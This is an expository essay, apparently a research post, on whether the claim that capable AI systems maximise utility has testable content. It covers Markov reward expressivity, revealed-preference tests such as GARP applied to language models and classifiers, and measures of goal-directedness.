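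It is less clear how the proposal applies to Ngo's traveller. A tour operator might want customers to make round trips, so some optimisation process distinguishes a round trip from staying at home. The more processes we include, the more outcomes we get and the less the claim excludes. Including only the process that trained the system would be more useful. If training scored a delivery robot solely on whether the parcel arrived, each run has two possible outcomes. But the robot may have learned to pursue something that didn't affect its score.

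Ngo replied, echoing Shah, that the proposal relies on facts about which goals we can expect agents to have, and that the coherence arguments don't help much once we argue from such facts. The second claim goes a little too far, because even if we know which results a system cares about, we need a further argument to conclude that its choices among them won't be circular.

Shah himself answered that he had been attacking a different claim, that any intelligent agent must maximise expected utility. He thought this claim was vacuous but still mattered because of what people infer from it. If mathematics determined everything about a superintelligent system except its utility function, we could make the system safe only by changing that function. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had made the claim only about highly optimised systems. Yudkowsky gave a probability of 75 per cent that any AI system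 powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would have been through strong and general optimisation. Shah became less confident that he had read Yudkowsky correctly, but would still have bet at even odds that he had the gist right. He thought Yudkowsky's tone showed that Yudkowsky considered the exceptions unlikely, and he wasn't sure how a powerful system was supposed to differ from a highly optimised one.

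### What a reward on states and actions cannot express

If we restrict what utility can depend on, we can prove results about what utility maximisation excludes. In reinforcement learning, researchers usually assume that the reward is *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, usually discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay.

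In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) investigate which tasks a reward of this kind can express. They imagine that Alice knows what she wants a learning agent, Bob, to do, but can tell him only by choosing his rewards. Her task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. They prove that each of these kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

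Their main example needs only two states and two actions. Suppose a dispatcher sends a robot to the bridge and the tunnel in turn, whatever the robot does. In each place, the robot can deliver its parcel (action 1) or bring it back (action 2). Write V(1,2) for the value of delivering from the bridge and bringing the parcel back from the tunnel, and similarly for the other policies. Alice wants the robot to deliver from exactly one of the two places, but doesn't care which. So V(1,2) and V(2,1) must both be higher than V(1,1) and V(2,2).

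The robot can't affect how often it visits each place. Let b and t be the discounted numbers of visits to the bridge and the tunnel. Then

V(i, j) = b·r(bridge, i) + t·r(tunnel, j),

and adding up the values of the policies in pairs gives

V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2),

because each side contains all four rewards exactly once, with the same weights. But if both mixed policies were better than both uniform ones, the left side would be larger. So no reward expresses Alice's task.

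For example, suppose the robot starts at the bridge and γ is 1/2, so that b = 4/3 and t = 2/3. If Alice gives a reward of 3 for delivering from the bridge and 3 for turning back at the tunnel, then V(1,2) = 6, V(1,1) = 4, V(2,2) = 2 and V(2,1) = 0. Of the two policies Alice likes, (1,2) now has the highest value of the four and (2,1) has the lowest.

Abel and colleagues show that Alice can't solve the problem by changing the discount or letting the robot's actions affect where it goes next. We can always get from a worse policy to the best one by changing the action in one state at a time, without lowering the value at any step. Any such path between the two mixed policies goes through a uniform policy, so that uniform policy must be at least as good as the worse mixed one.

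Because of the same equation, it matters whether Alice needs the acceptable policies to be equally good. Suppose she accepts every policy except turning back in both places. If the three acceptable policies have the same value v, the fourth has value v + v − v = v, so it is just as good. But if she only needs all three to be better than the fourth, a reward of 1 for each delivery is enough.

Tasks like these aren't rare. In small environments, typically with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, and checked whether a reward could express them. In nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the policies in a set became less alike. They also prove that even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

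The theorems rule out some rankings of policies, but they don't show that an observer could find a robot whose policy maximises no Markov reward. To test a ranking, the observer would have to know how the robot compares policies that it doesn't follow. And if a policy depends only on the current state, Shah's construction still works, because its reward is then Markov. Requiring the reward to be Markov does exclude some behaviour that depends on the past. For example, if a robot delivers from the bridge on every other visit and turns back on the others, no Markov reward makes this better than both always delivering and always turning back there.

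### The axiom behind cumulative reward

Abel and colleagues found tasks that Markov rewards can't express, but didn't say exactly what conditions an agent's preferences must meet for such a reward to exist. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives those conditions for preferences about histories, including lotteries over them.

If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, there is a utility function u over histories. It is then easy to define a reward for taking a step s after a history h:

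r(s; h) = u(h followed by s) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. So the four axioms guarantee that some reward exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. An agent with limited memory might be unable to compute it.

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Write sA for the history that begins with the step s and continues with the history A. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that for every step s there is a number γ(s) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

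u(sA) − u(sB) = γ(s)·[u(A) − u(B)].

They actually state the axiom as indifference between two lotteries, so that it doesn't presuppose a utility function. If γ(s) is 1, for example, an agent must be indifferent between an even chance of sA or B and an even chance of sB or A. It has to go through s with the same probability either way, so the axiom says that it doesn't mind which history s delays. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have a utility function of the form

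u(sA) = r(s) + γ(s)·u(A).

Because γ(s) is never negative, a first step can weaken or remove a preference about what comes next, but can't reverse it. Alice's preferences violate this requirement. If the robot delivers from the bridge, she wants it to turn back at the tunnel, which requires turning back to have a higher utility than delivering. If it turns back at the bridge, she wants it to deliver from the tunnel, which requires the reverse.

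The writer of the timeless book can satisfy the axiom. Suppose a year with readers has r = 0 and γ = 1, while a year without any has r = −1 and γ = 0. A perfect record is then worth 0, and any record with a gap is worth −1, because nothing after the first gap counts. These values capture her aim exactly, even though no snapshot could show whether she had achieved it. A fixed discount above 0 wouldn't work, because she would still care about later readers after she had failed. Bowling and colleagues credit Silviu Pitis with showing in 2019 that a fixed discount can't capture every preference we might consider rational.

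So an outcome can be something between a state and a history, although Ngo presents only those two options. But the five axioms allow his circular traveller, because each step includes an action and the agent may find the three journeys rewarding. To exclude the traveller, we would also have to stop the reward from depending on the journeys.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for three classes of task: multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal. An example of a multi-objective task is keeping the worse-served of two districts as well supplied as possible. In risk-sensitive tasks, the agent cares about more than the average result. Modal tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Maurice's worry about cowardice is a bit like a modal task, because it depends on an option he didn't take.

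All of these results depend on what the states leave out. Suppose we split the tunnel state in two, according to whether the robot has just delivered from the bridge. Alice can then give a reward of 1 for turning back if the robot has delivered, and 1 for delivering if it hasn't. Each trip to both places earns 1 if it includes exactly one delivery and 0 otherwise, so a Markov reward now expresses her task. The same kind of split made Maurice's preferences consistent.

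With a language model, the state is normally the whole text so far, so a Markov reward can depend on anything in the conversation. To show that the model's choices are inconsistent, an experimenter has to decide which differences between texts to ignore. If the model picks the first option whether she lists A before B or B before A, its choices conflict only if she assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the order.

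## Which choices can contradict utility maximisation

Alva and Doğan's test works only if the observer knows which choices merely broke a tie. Economists avoid this problem by observing how people spend money. If someone buys one basket of goods when she could have bought a cheaper one, she probably didn't find them equally good, because she could have taken the cheaper basket and spent the change on something else. The best-developed tests of utility maximisation use this idea, and researchers have recently applied them to language models.

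### Two purchases that no utility function fits

Suppose a shop sells bread and cheese. On Monday, a loaf costs £2 and a cheese costs £1, and a shopper buys four loaves and one cheese. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and she buys one loaf and four cheeses. She spends £9 each day, but the other day's basket would have cost only £6.

On Monday, she could have bought Tuesday's basket and spent the other £3 on one more loaf and one more cheese, which would have given her (2,5). If more is better, her choice on Monday implies that

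U(4,1) ≥ U(2,5) > U(1,4).

On Tuesday, she could have had (5,2) in the same way, so

U(1,4) ≥ U(5,2) > U(4,1).

No function can satisfy both lines. If she had instead bought (1,4) on Monday and (4,1) on Tuesday, she would have spent £6 each day, and the other basket would have cost £9. We could then infer nothing from either purchase about how she ranks the two baskets.

Buying x when y cost no more reveals that x is at least as good as y, and buying x when y cost less reveals that x is strictly better. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, forbids any cycle of these comparisons that includes a strict one.

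Anyone who maximises a utility function that increases with each good obeys GARP. In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse for any finite list of purchases. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey the many results that grew out of his theorem, which establishes that the following conditions are equivalent:

- The purchases obey GARP.
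- There is a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase t, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ·pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
- Some continuous, concave utility function that increases with each good fits all the purchases.

The term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more basket s would have cost than basket t at the prices of purchase t. For the shopper, it is −3 on both days. So u₂ must be at most u₁ − 3λ₁, and u₁ must be at most u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. Even for a long list of purchases, a computer can quickly check whether any numbers satisfy the inequalities and, if they do, build a utility function from them. The theory is therefore testable in Alva and Doğan's sense as well as falsifiable.

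A utility function is concave if, roughly, extra goods matter less to an agent the more it already has. Assuming concavity adds no testable restriction on the shopper here, because if any increasing function fits a finite list of purchases, a concave one does too. Echenique (2019) calls this the best-known implication of Afriat's theorem in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*.

### How badly the choices fail

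A shopper can violate GARP whether she wastes a penny or half her money, so Afriat proposed a measure of how serious a violation is. We assume only that the shopper liked her £9 basket at least as much as everything costing up to £9 × e, where e is a fraction, rather than everything costing up to the full £9. The *efficiency index* is the largest e at which some increasing utility function fits all her choices.

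The contradiction between Monday and Tuesday remains as long as £9 × e is more than £6, so the index is 6/9 = 2/3. At that value, this function fits both purchases:

U(bread, cheese) = the smaller of 2·bread + cheese and bread + 2·cheese.

This utility function gives both baskets a utility of 6. A basket of two loaves and two cheeses has the same utility and would have cost £6 on either day, so on this account the shopper wasted a third of her money.

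Someone's choices can violate GARP and still have a perfect index of 1. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives an example. A shopper pays £12 for (4,4) at prices (2,1), when (2,5) would have cost £9. She then pays £12 for (2,5) at prices (1,2), when (4,4) would have cost exactly £12. This violates GARP, but reducing her budgets by any amount removes the violation, so the index is still 1. A tiny change to her first basket would also have removed it. The paper proves that no index can both change smoothly with the data and give a perfect score only to choices that obey GARP.

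### Where the content comes from

The contradiction depends on assuming that the buyer prefers more of each good to less. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (Chambers and Echenique, 2022) assumes this to exclude constant utility functions, which would fit any purchases. The assumption is stronger for a language model, which has no use for food, than for a shopper, who can give away food she doesn't want. An experimenter who asks a model to buy food has to assume that the model wants more of each kind, or is playing someone who does.

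The contradiction also depends on bread and cheese being the same goods on both days. Suppose the shopper enjoys serving whichever food is more expensive. With £9, she can afford four units of the more expensive food and has £1 left for one unit of the other, which is what she bought each time. If we count expensive bread and cheap bread as different outcomes, a utility function fits her choices.

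The claim also rules out more choices if we assume more about the agent. Suppose the two numbers in each basket are payments, the first for heads and the second for tails on a fair coin. Then (4,1) and (1,4) offer the same chances of the same payments. An agent that cares only about those chances and prefers larger payments would not have spent £9 on one gamble on Monday when an equally good one cost £6, so that single purchase contradicts the claim. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a general version of GARP for cases like this, in which researchers decide what counts as better, such as a higher chance of a large payment or getting the same money sooner.

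GARP on its own doesn't test whether an agent maximises *expected* utility, which is what writers on AI usually have in mind. Echenique describes a stronger axiom for agents who dislike risk. If such an agent buys a larger payment for one state of the world than for another, the first state must be more likely or payments in it must be cheaper. The axiom combines such comparisons across purchases, so some choices obey GARP but contradict expected utility theory.

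### Separating the refutable part of a theory from the rest

Echenique defines a theory's empirical content as all the data sets consistent with it. This carries the same information as the definition used so far, since the remaining data sets are the ones the theory rules out. Christopher Chambers, Federico Echenique and Eran Shmaya give a formal account in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (2014). They weaken a theory just enough to remove every claim that observations could not refute, and treat what remains as its empirical content. They prove that this content can always be written as a list of prohibitions, each of which forbids some finite combination of observed facts.

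GARP forbids certain combinations of purchases. If one purchase reveals x to be at least as good as y, no other purchase may reveal y to be strictly better than x, and the same applies to longer chains. Completeness doesn't forbid any combination of choices. If an observer has never seen an agent choose between two options, that isn't evidence that the agent fails to rank them.

Given only finitely many comparisons, the claim that an agent has a utility function also rules out no more than the claim that its preferences are complete and transitive. Suppose an agent always prefers the basket with more bread, however small the difference, and considers cheese only to break ties. If quantities can vary continuously, its preferences are complete and transitive, but no utility function represents them. A finite list of comparisons can't reveal this, because a function that gives bread enough weight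 relative to cheese will fit all of them. Boland was therefore right that parts of the maximisation hypothesis can't be refuted, though the ban on cyclic preferences is testable.

### How easily random choices pass

Passing a test means little if almost any choices would have passed. Suppose the shopper had divided her £9 between bread and cheese at random each day, with every division equally likely. Her choices would have violated GARP only if she had spent more than two thirds of her money on the dearer food on both days. The chance of this is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so eight out of nine random shoppers would have passed. If her budget had changed but the prices had not, no shopper could have failed.

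The *power* of a test is the chance that random choices fail it. More purchases usually increase power, because they create more opportunities for a cycle. Adding goods can reduce it. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of all possible choices that obey GARP approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. The proof assumes that relative prices stay within fixed bounds and continue to vary across goods.

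To see why, suppose the shop sells twenty foods, ten priced like bread and ten priced like cheese. The shopper still violates GARP only if she spends more than two thirds of her money on the ten more expensive foods on both days. With two foods, a random shopper had a one in three chance of doing this on each day. With twenty, random spending tends to even out between the two groups, so the chance on each day is only about 6.5 per cent. Her chance of violating GARP therefore falls from 1 in 9 to about 1 in 240.

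The effect is large even for moderate numbers of goods. Crawford and Tian simulated purchases with prices that varied about as much as those in grocery records from 2,100 households in the Denver area. With ten purchases, more than 90 per cent of random choices passed once there were nine goods. With fifty purchases, 95 per cent passed by the time there were twenty goods. One remedy is to assume that preferences divide into groups, so that how someone ranks cheeses doesn't depend on how much fruit she has, though this restricts what the agent may value. With 24 goods and ten purchases, almost all random choices obey GARP, but no more than 7 per cent pass if the goods must also form six separate groups of four.

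The theorem is about purchases, but a similar problem is likely to arise for learned agents. A coding agent's work varies in speed, cost, security, readability and many other respects. If we see the agent make only a few choices between projects that differ in all these ways, we should expect some ranking to fit those choices, whatever process produced them. Experimenters can reduce the problem by collecting thousands of choices from an AI system. They can also restrict the options to two goods, which makes the test powerful but shows only how the system behaves in a simplified world.

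### A budget test of GPT in 2023

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used such a simplified world to test GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. The model had to divide 100 points between two goods 25 times, at varying prices. The task had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for the decision-maker or for a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. Each version was run 100 times, giving 10,000 decisions in all. A parallel experiment recruited 347 people in the United States.

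Of the 100 runs, 95 obeyed GARP exactly for risk, 89 for time, 81 for sharing with a stranger and 92 for food. The test was powerful, since 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers failed it. Chen and colleagues reported these average efficiency scores:

| Choice | People | GPT | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
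| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The fourth column shows the results when prices were stated as points per unit instead of units per point, with nothing else changed. The last column shows the results when the model picked one of eleven divisions instead of proposing its own. People also became less consistent under these changes, but by less than GPT did. We can't explain GPT's drop in consistency by saying that it had different but stable preferences under each wording, because its choices conflicted with one another within a single wording.

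### Portfolio choices by twelve models in 2026

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4. Each model had to choose between two investment portfolios by answering with a single letter, without reasoning first. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return, from 2 to 18 per cent, and its standard deviation, a measure of risk, from 10 to 55 per cent.

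They begin with a proof that connects language models to a standard economic model of choice. A language model gives each possible next token, such as a letter, a score, and the scores determine the probabilities by the same formula as in Boltzmann rationality, with scores in place of expected utilities. An agent would choose the same way if it added a certain kind of random noise to the utility of every option and took the highest total. This match isn't evidence that the model has a utility function, because it holds for any network that picks tokens this way, even an untrained one. As with Shah's construction, the utilities come straight from the behaviour. The claim that the model has a utility function rules out some behaviour only when a single ranking has to fit the scores from many prompts.

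Much of the models' behaviour did fit such a ranking. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it every time. Whenever a model favoured one portfolio over a second and the second over a third, Buchanan and Foster also checked whether it favoured the first over the third, as transitivity requires. A model choosing at random would pass half the time. Four models passed every time. The paper's text gives the lowest score as 0.957, but its table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857.

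The models did much worse when the two portfolios were identical. A model would score 1 if it chose each letter half the time, as an unbiased model should, and 0 if it always chose the same letter. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. Buchanan and Foster consider this bias harmless, because the model gets the same portfolio either way. To stop it from distorting their other tests, they showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

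Averaging across the two orders can make the models look more consistent than their choices are. Suppose that coming first adds 3 to a portfolio's score, and being the better portfolio adds 1. The better one wins by 4 when it comes first and loses by 2 when it comes second. Its average lead is (4 − 2)/2 = 1, so it counts as the preferred portfolio, even though the model favours the worse one whenever that comes first. The transitivity scores therefore describe the models' choices after the researchers have averaged out the effect of order, but a seller who controlled the order could still exploit that effect.

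Two of their other measures have less to do with utility maximisation than their names suggest. The "completeness" score measures how reliably a model answered with one of the permitted letters. It doesn't test the Completeness axiom, because a model that couldn't compare two portfolios would still have had to pick a letter. The "independence of irrelevant alternatives" score measures whether the odds between two portfolios changed when a third, worse than both, was added. Gemma 4 scored lowest, at 0.122, and a single comparison with that score would mean that the odds had changed about fifteenfold. But a low score doesn't contradict utility maximisation, because a model can change how strongly it favours one portfolio without changing which one it favours.

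Buchanan and Foster then fitted a particular utility function to each model's choices:

V = μ − β·(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures dislike of risk. Every model disliked risk, with β ranging from 0.0031 for one version of Qwen 3 to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Suppose one portfolio returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. The function predicts that this version of Qwen will take the second, worth 6.9 against 4.6, and that Ministral will take the first, worth 3.6 against −1.4. Observation could easily refute such a prediction. For the seven models whose scores the authors could read directly, the function accounted for between 89 and 98 per cent of the variation in how strongly the models favoured one portfolio over the other.

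The researchers could also change a model's attitude to risk. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards β = 0.0001 in one experiment and 0.0045 in another, then tested it on pairs of portfolios it hadn't seen. They recovered values of 0.000087 and 0.00456, close to the targets, though both targets fall just outside the ranges implied by the standard errors. The trained models also treated identical portfolios almost equally. This shows that training can produce choices that fit a chosen utility function on new examples of the same task. It is weaker evidence for the selection argument, because the researchers trained the model directly on the odds implied by the function and penalised cycles, rather than rewarding it for good results and waiting for consistency to emerge.

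These results all concern quick answers about portfolios described by two numbers. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the preferences would persist with longer reasoning. Comparing outcomes of very different kinds is a harder test of whether one utility function fits a model.

### Classifiers and the cost of attention

We can ask whether an image classifier acts like an agent that values correct answers but finds it an effort to look closely, even though it doesn't buy anything. Economists have worked out what conditions such an agent's choices must satisfy, even if nobody knows how much effort its attention takes.

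One condition of utility maximisation is that the agent couldn't do better by changing its answer. Suppose a classifier labels 100 chest X-rays as showing pneumonia, and 30 of the patients have it. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 3 for a missed case, the labels incur a total penalty of 70, while calling all 100 clear would incur 90. But if the penalty for a missed case is only 2, calling them all clear would incur 60, so the labels contradict the claim that the classifier is minimising the total penalty.

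A second condition applies to how the agent divides its attention between tasks. Like GARP, it rules out any arrangement that the agent could have rearranged to be better off. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 in an easy-going clinic and 2 in a strict one, and a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time in the first and 80 per cent in the second. It earns an average of 0.9·1 + 0.8·2 = 2.5 from one scan in each clinic. If it had swapped the methods it uses to examine scans in the two clinics, it would have earned 0.8·1 + 0.9·2 = 2.6 for the same total effort. So no utility maximiser would divide its attention this way, however much effort each method takes.

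In *Modeling Machine Learning* (2022), Andrew Caplin, Daniel Martin and Philip Marx applied this theory to a neural network they trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They varied how heavily training penalised different mistakes. They first tested the idea that the network does as well as it can within a fixed capacity. If that were true, any way of examining scans available under one set of penalties would also be available under another. The results contradicted this model and fitted better with the idea that learning takes resources, so the network learns more when more is at stake.

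In 2021, Kunal Pattanayak and Vikram Krishnamurthy tested 200 image classifiers with five kinds of architecture. They found that the classifiers behaved as if they were maximising utility with a penalty for acquiring information. They also used the fitted model to predict how well classifiers would perform under other training settings, with a reported accuracy above 94 per cent. Successful predictions are better evidence than a good fit, because a researcher who chooses the utilities and penalties after seeing the data has a lot of freedom to make the model fit.

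It is less clear which agent these tests describe. Caplin, Martin and Marx had to retrain the network whenever they changed the penalties, so they were comparing several trained networks. The consistency they found is a property of the training process and the architecture together. It doesn't show that any single trained classifier weighs the value of a correct answer against the effort of finding it.

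### What a pass shows

An agent can obey GARP even if nothing inside it resembles a utility function. Suppose a shopper always spends half her money on bread and half on cheese because she was taught to. At any prices, this maximises the quantity of bread times the quantity of cheese she can buy, so her choices can never violate GARP. A shopper who buys only bread can't violate it either.

Chen and colleagues tried to rule out trivial patterns by checking whether GPT bought less of a good when its relative price rose. It did, with correlations between −0.95 and −0.99. The grandmother's rule would also have passed this check, with a correlation of −1, because someone who spends a fixed amount on a good buys less of it when its price rises.

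The preferences Chen and colleagues estimated for GPT also fit a simple rule. In all four kinds of choice, the model gave the two goods nearly equal weight, and its estimated utility function was close to √A + √B, where A and B are the quantities. An agent with that function divides its points in proportion to how many units of each good a point will buy. If a point buys two units of A or one of B, it puts about 67 points on A and 33 on B. The original prompt included those unit numbers, so a model could produce nearly the same choices by dividing its points in the ratio of the two numbers. The lower scores with reworded prices are at least consistent with this shortcut, though Chen and colleagues didn't investigate what caused them.

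An experimenter could distinguish the shortcut from a response to the goods themselves by changing what a unit contains. She could halve the size of a unit of meat, keep the number of units per point the same, and tell the model about the change. A model that divides its points using the printed numbers would not change its spending, while one that responds to the amount of meat would.

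## Whether simple utility functions supply the missing content

Shah's construction copies an agent's policy into a utility function, so the function is roughly as complicated as the behaviour it explains. This suggests that defenders of utility maximisation could give their claim some content by saying that a *simple* utility function describes capable agents well, rather than just that such agents maximise some utility function. A table of a chess program's moves in every position would be vast, but "it tries to win" predicts many of them. No description that short would predict the moves of a program that chose them by tossing coins.

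### Counting bits on a grid

Suppose an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid and can go up, down, left or right. Its policy is a table with one move for each square. Specifying one of four moves takes two bits, or two yes-or-no answers, so the table takes 200 bits and there are 2²⁰⁰ possible tables.

Now suppose the agent always takes a shortest route to one square. We can describe it by naming the square and adding a planner, a program that finds shortest routes. Naming the square takes about 7 bits, because 2⁷ = 128 is the smallest power of two that covers all 100 squares. The planner also needs a rule for ties, such as moving sideways first. If the planner takes 120 bits, the full description takes 127, which is 73 fewer than the table. The saving grows with the grid because the planner stays the same length. With 1,000 by 1,000 squares, the table would take two million bits, while naming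 the square would take about 20.

This kind of description rarely saves any bits when the agent's table came from coin tosses. A utility function that made all the agent's moves optimal would generally have to record the right move for each square, which takes 200 bits, as many as the table itself, and the planner adds more. A description shorter than 150 bits is almost never available, because there are fewer than 2¹⁵⁰ of them and 2²⁰⁰ possible tables. At most one table in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion, can have one.

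The claim that the agent is heading for some square excludes nearly every possible table of moves. For any goal, 81 squares share neither its row nor its column, and each has two equally good moves. Another 18 have only one. If the run ends at the goal, any of the four moves can be listed there. So 2⁸¹ × 4 = 2⁸³ tables are optimal for a given goal, and fewer than 2⁹⁰ are optimal for at least one of the hundred goals. A random table has less than one chance in 2¹¹⁰ of being among them.

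The goal also supports predictions that the table doesn't. Thirty entries in a table of a hundred imply nothing about the other seventy, but an observer who has seen the agent head for the same square from thirty starting points can predict its route from the other squares, and the detour it will take if someone builds a wall.

However, some agents without goals also have simple utility functions. "Always move up" is a very short policy, and a function that gives 1 for each upward move is nearly as short. The same is true of Shah's twitching robot. So the claim has to be that a goal and a planner together describe the agent more briefly than any direct rule for its behaviour.

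Finding a utility function simpler than a lookup table of a network's behaviour isn't enough to show that the network has goals, either. If a language model reads 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs, and no physical object could store a separate response to each. Every trained network is therefore far simpler than its table, whether or not it has goals.

### Agents and devices

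Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use Bayes' rule to make this comparison in *Agents and Devices*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system either mechanically or as if it had beliefs and desires. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor explanation of a falling stone because it doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is about as easy to explain either way. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter explanation than a list of the network's weights.

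A *device*, in their terminology, is a system that we describe directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs. An *agent* is one that we describe by the function it optimises. If an observer starts with even odds, then after watching the system she should believe

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D),

where G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents she considers possible, and D is the same average over devices. The averaging penalises vagueness, because a set of hypotheses that covers many possible behaviours can't give a high probability to each.

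Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent headed for one balloon and sometimes made mistakes. Each possible device chose its move using only its last move and what was in the next cell. There are 24 combinations of these, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules. The table shows the negative logarithm of each average, so a lower number means a better explanation.

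| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changed its target on the way | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Each 1-point difference in score multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For the direct route to a balloon, the odds favour the agent explanation by more than 900 to 1. For the clumsy route, they favour it by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach. The random triangle is like the coin-tossing agent, and explaining it by a goal or by a reactive rule does slightly worse than guessing every move with probability 1/4, which would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6.

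The result for the triangle that changed its target depends on which agents the observer considers. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the agent score fell from 92.1 to 30.3, well below the device's 64.5. Their formula treats each switch as improbable, so every switch counts against the agent explanation. Without this penalty, an agent could have a new goal at every step, and goals would explain any behaviour.

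The choice of hypotheses matters in the other cases too. "It wants to avoid walls" might have explained the triangle that followed walls, but the only goals on the list were balloons. To avoid listing hypotheses by hand, we could consider every possible program and weight each by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. But a device could then contain a planner, because "Work out the shortest route to the red balloon and take it" is itself a rule from inputs to outputs. Describing an agent as a device would therefore add at most the length of the planner to the description.

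Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs that take a long time to run, so that a device is penalised for planning. If agents are exempt from this penalty, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily, for example by doubling the length of the utility function when calculating its weight.

### How much a goal helps to predict

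*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Its measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour when we assume that it is pursuing a certain goal.

Suppose a mouse finds cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. To test whether it is pursuing cheese, we need to know how a cheese-seeker would behave at every level of competence. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that gets cheese that often, so that the model assumes nothing else about the mouse. These policies have the same form as Boltzmann rationality, with β again measuring how reliably the mouse picks the better option. The score is

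MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the actual policy, π_β is the model, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts each action, and the second measures how well a random guess does. In longer tasks, π_β also accounts for what each action makes possible later.

The model that best predicts the mouse's moves assigns probability 0.8 to a move towards the cheese. Its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and a blind guess scores ln ½ = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69. In bits, the two values are 0.28 and 1, which is how much knowing the goal shortens the description of each move on average.

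A system that acts at random always scores 0, and so does any system when the goal is something it can't affect. The maximum score goes to the uniquely best policy for the goal and also to the uniquely worst one, because β can be negative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, since this is no more likely to be an accident than always finding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

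If we don't know an agent's goal, we can take its highest score over a set of utility functions, but the result depends on which functions are in the set. For example, a mouse that goes left wherever the cheese is gets cheese half the time, just as a random mouse would, so it scores 0 under every utility function that depends only on the cheese. If we add functions that depend on the mouse's own moves, it scores 0.69 under one that values going left.

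Adding utility functions to the set can never lower the score. Once the set includes every function of situations and actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum, for the same reason that Shah's construction works. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goals over variables that exclude the system's actions, and say it wouldn't be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. They mention penalising complicated functions as an alternative, but don't do so. So the content of their measure comes from limiting what counts as an outcome, and a very complicated function of the permitted variables counts as much as a simple one.

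The utility function that best predicts an agent can differ from the reward it was optimised for, as one MEG experiment shows. The experiment used agents with optimal policies on a windy 4 by 10 grid beside a cliff, and enlarged the goal from one square to four. MEG for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies achieve an easier goal, so achieving it is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. But MEG stayed between 32 and 36 for the utility function that a search found to predict the agent best. The agent always went for the nearest goal squares, so a function that valued only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward did.

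MEG also reflects only the situations an agent encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may get very different scores if that move leads them into different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment and measuring again might separate real goals from ones that happened to fit. For a delivery robot trained while the tunnel was closed, that would mean opening the tunnel.

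### Policies that random rewards produce

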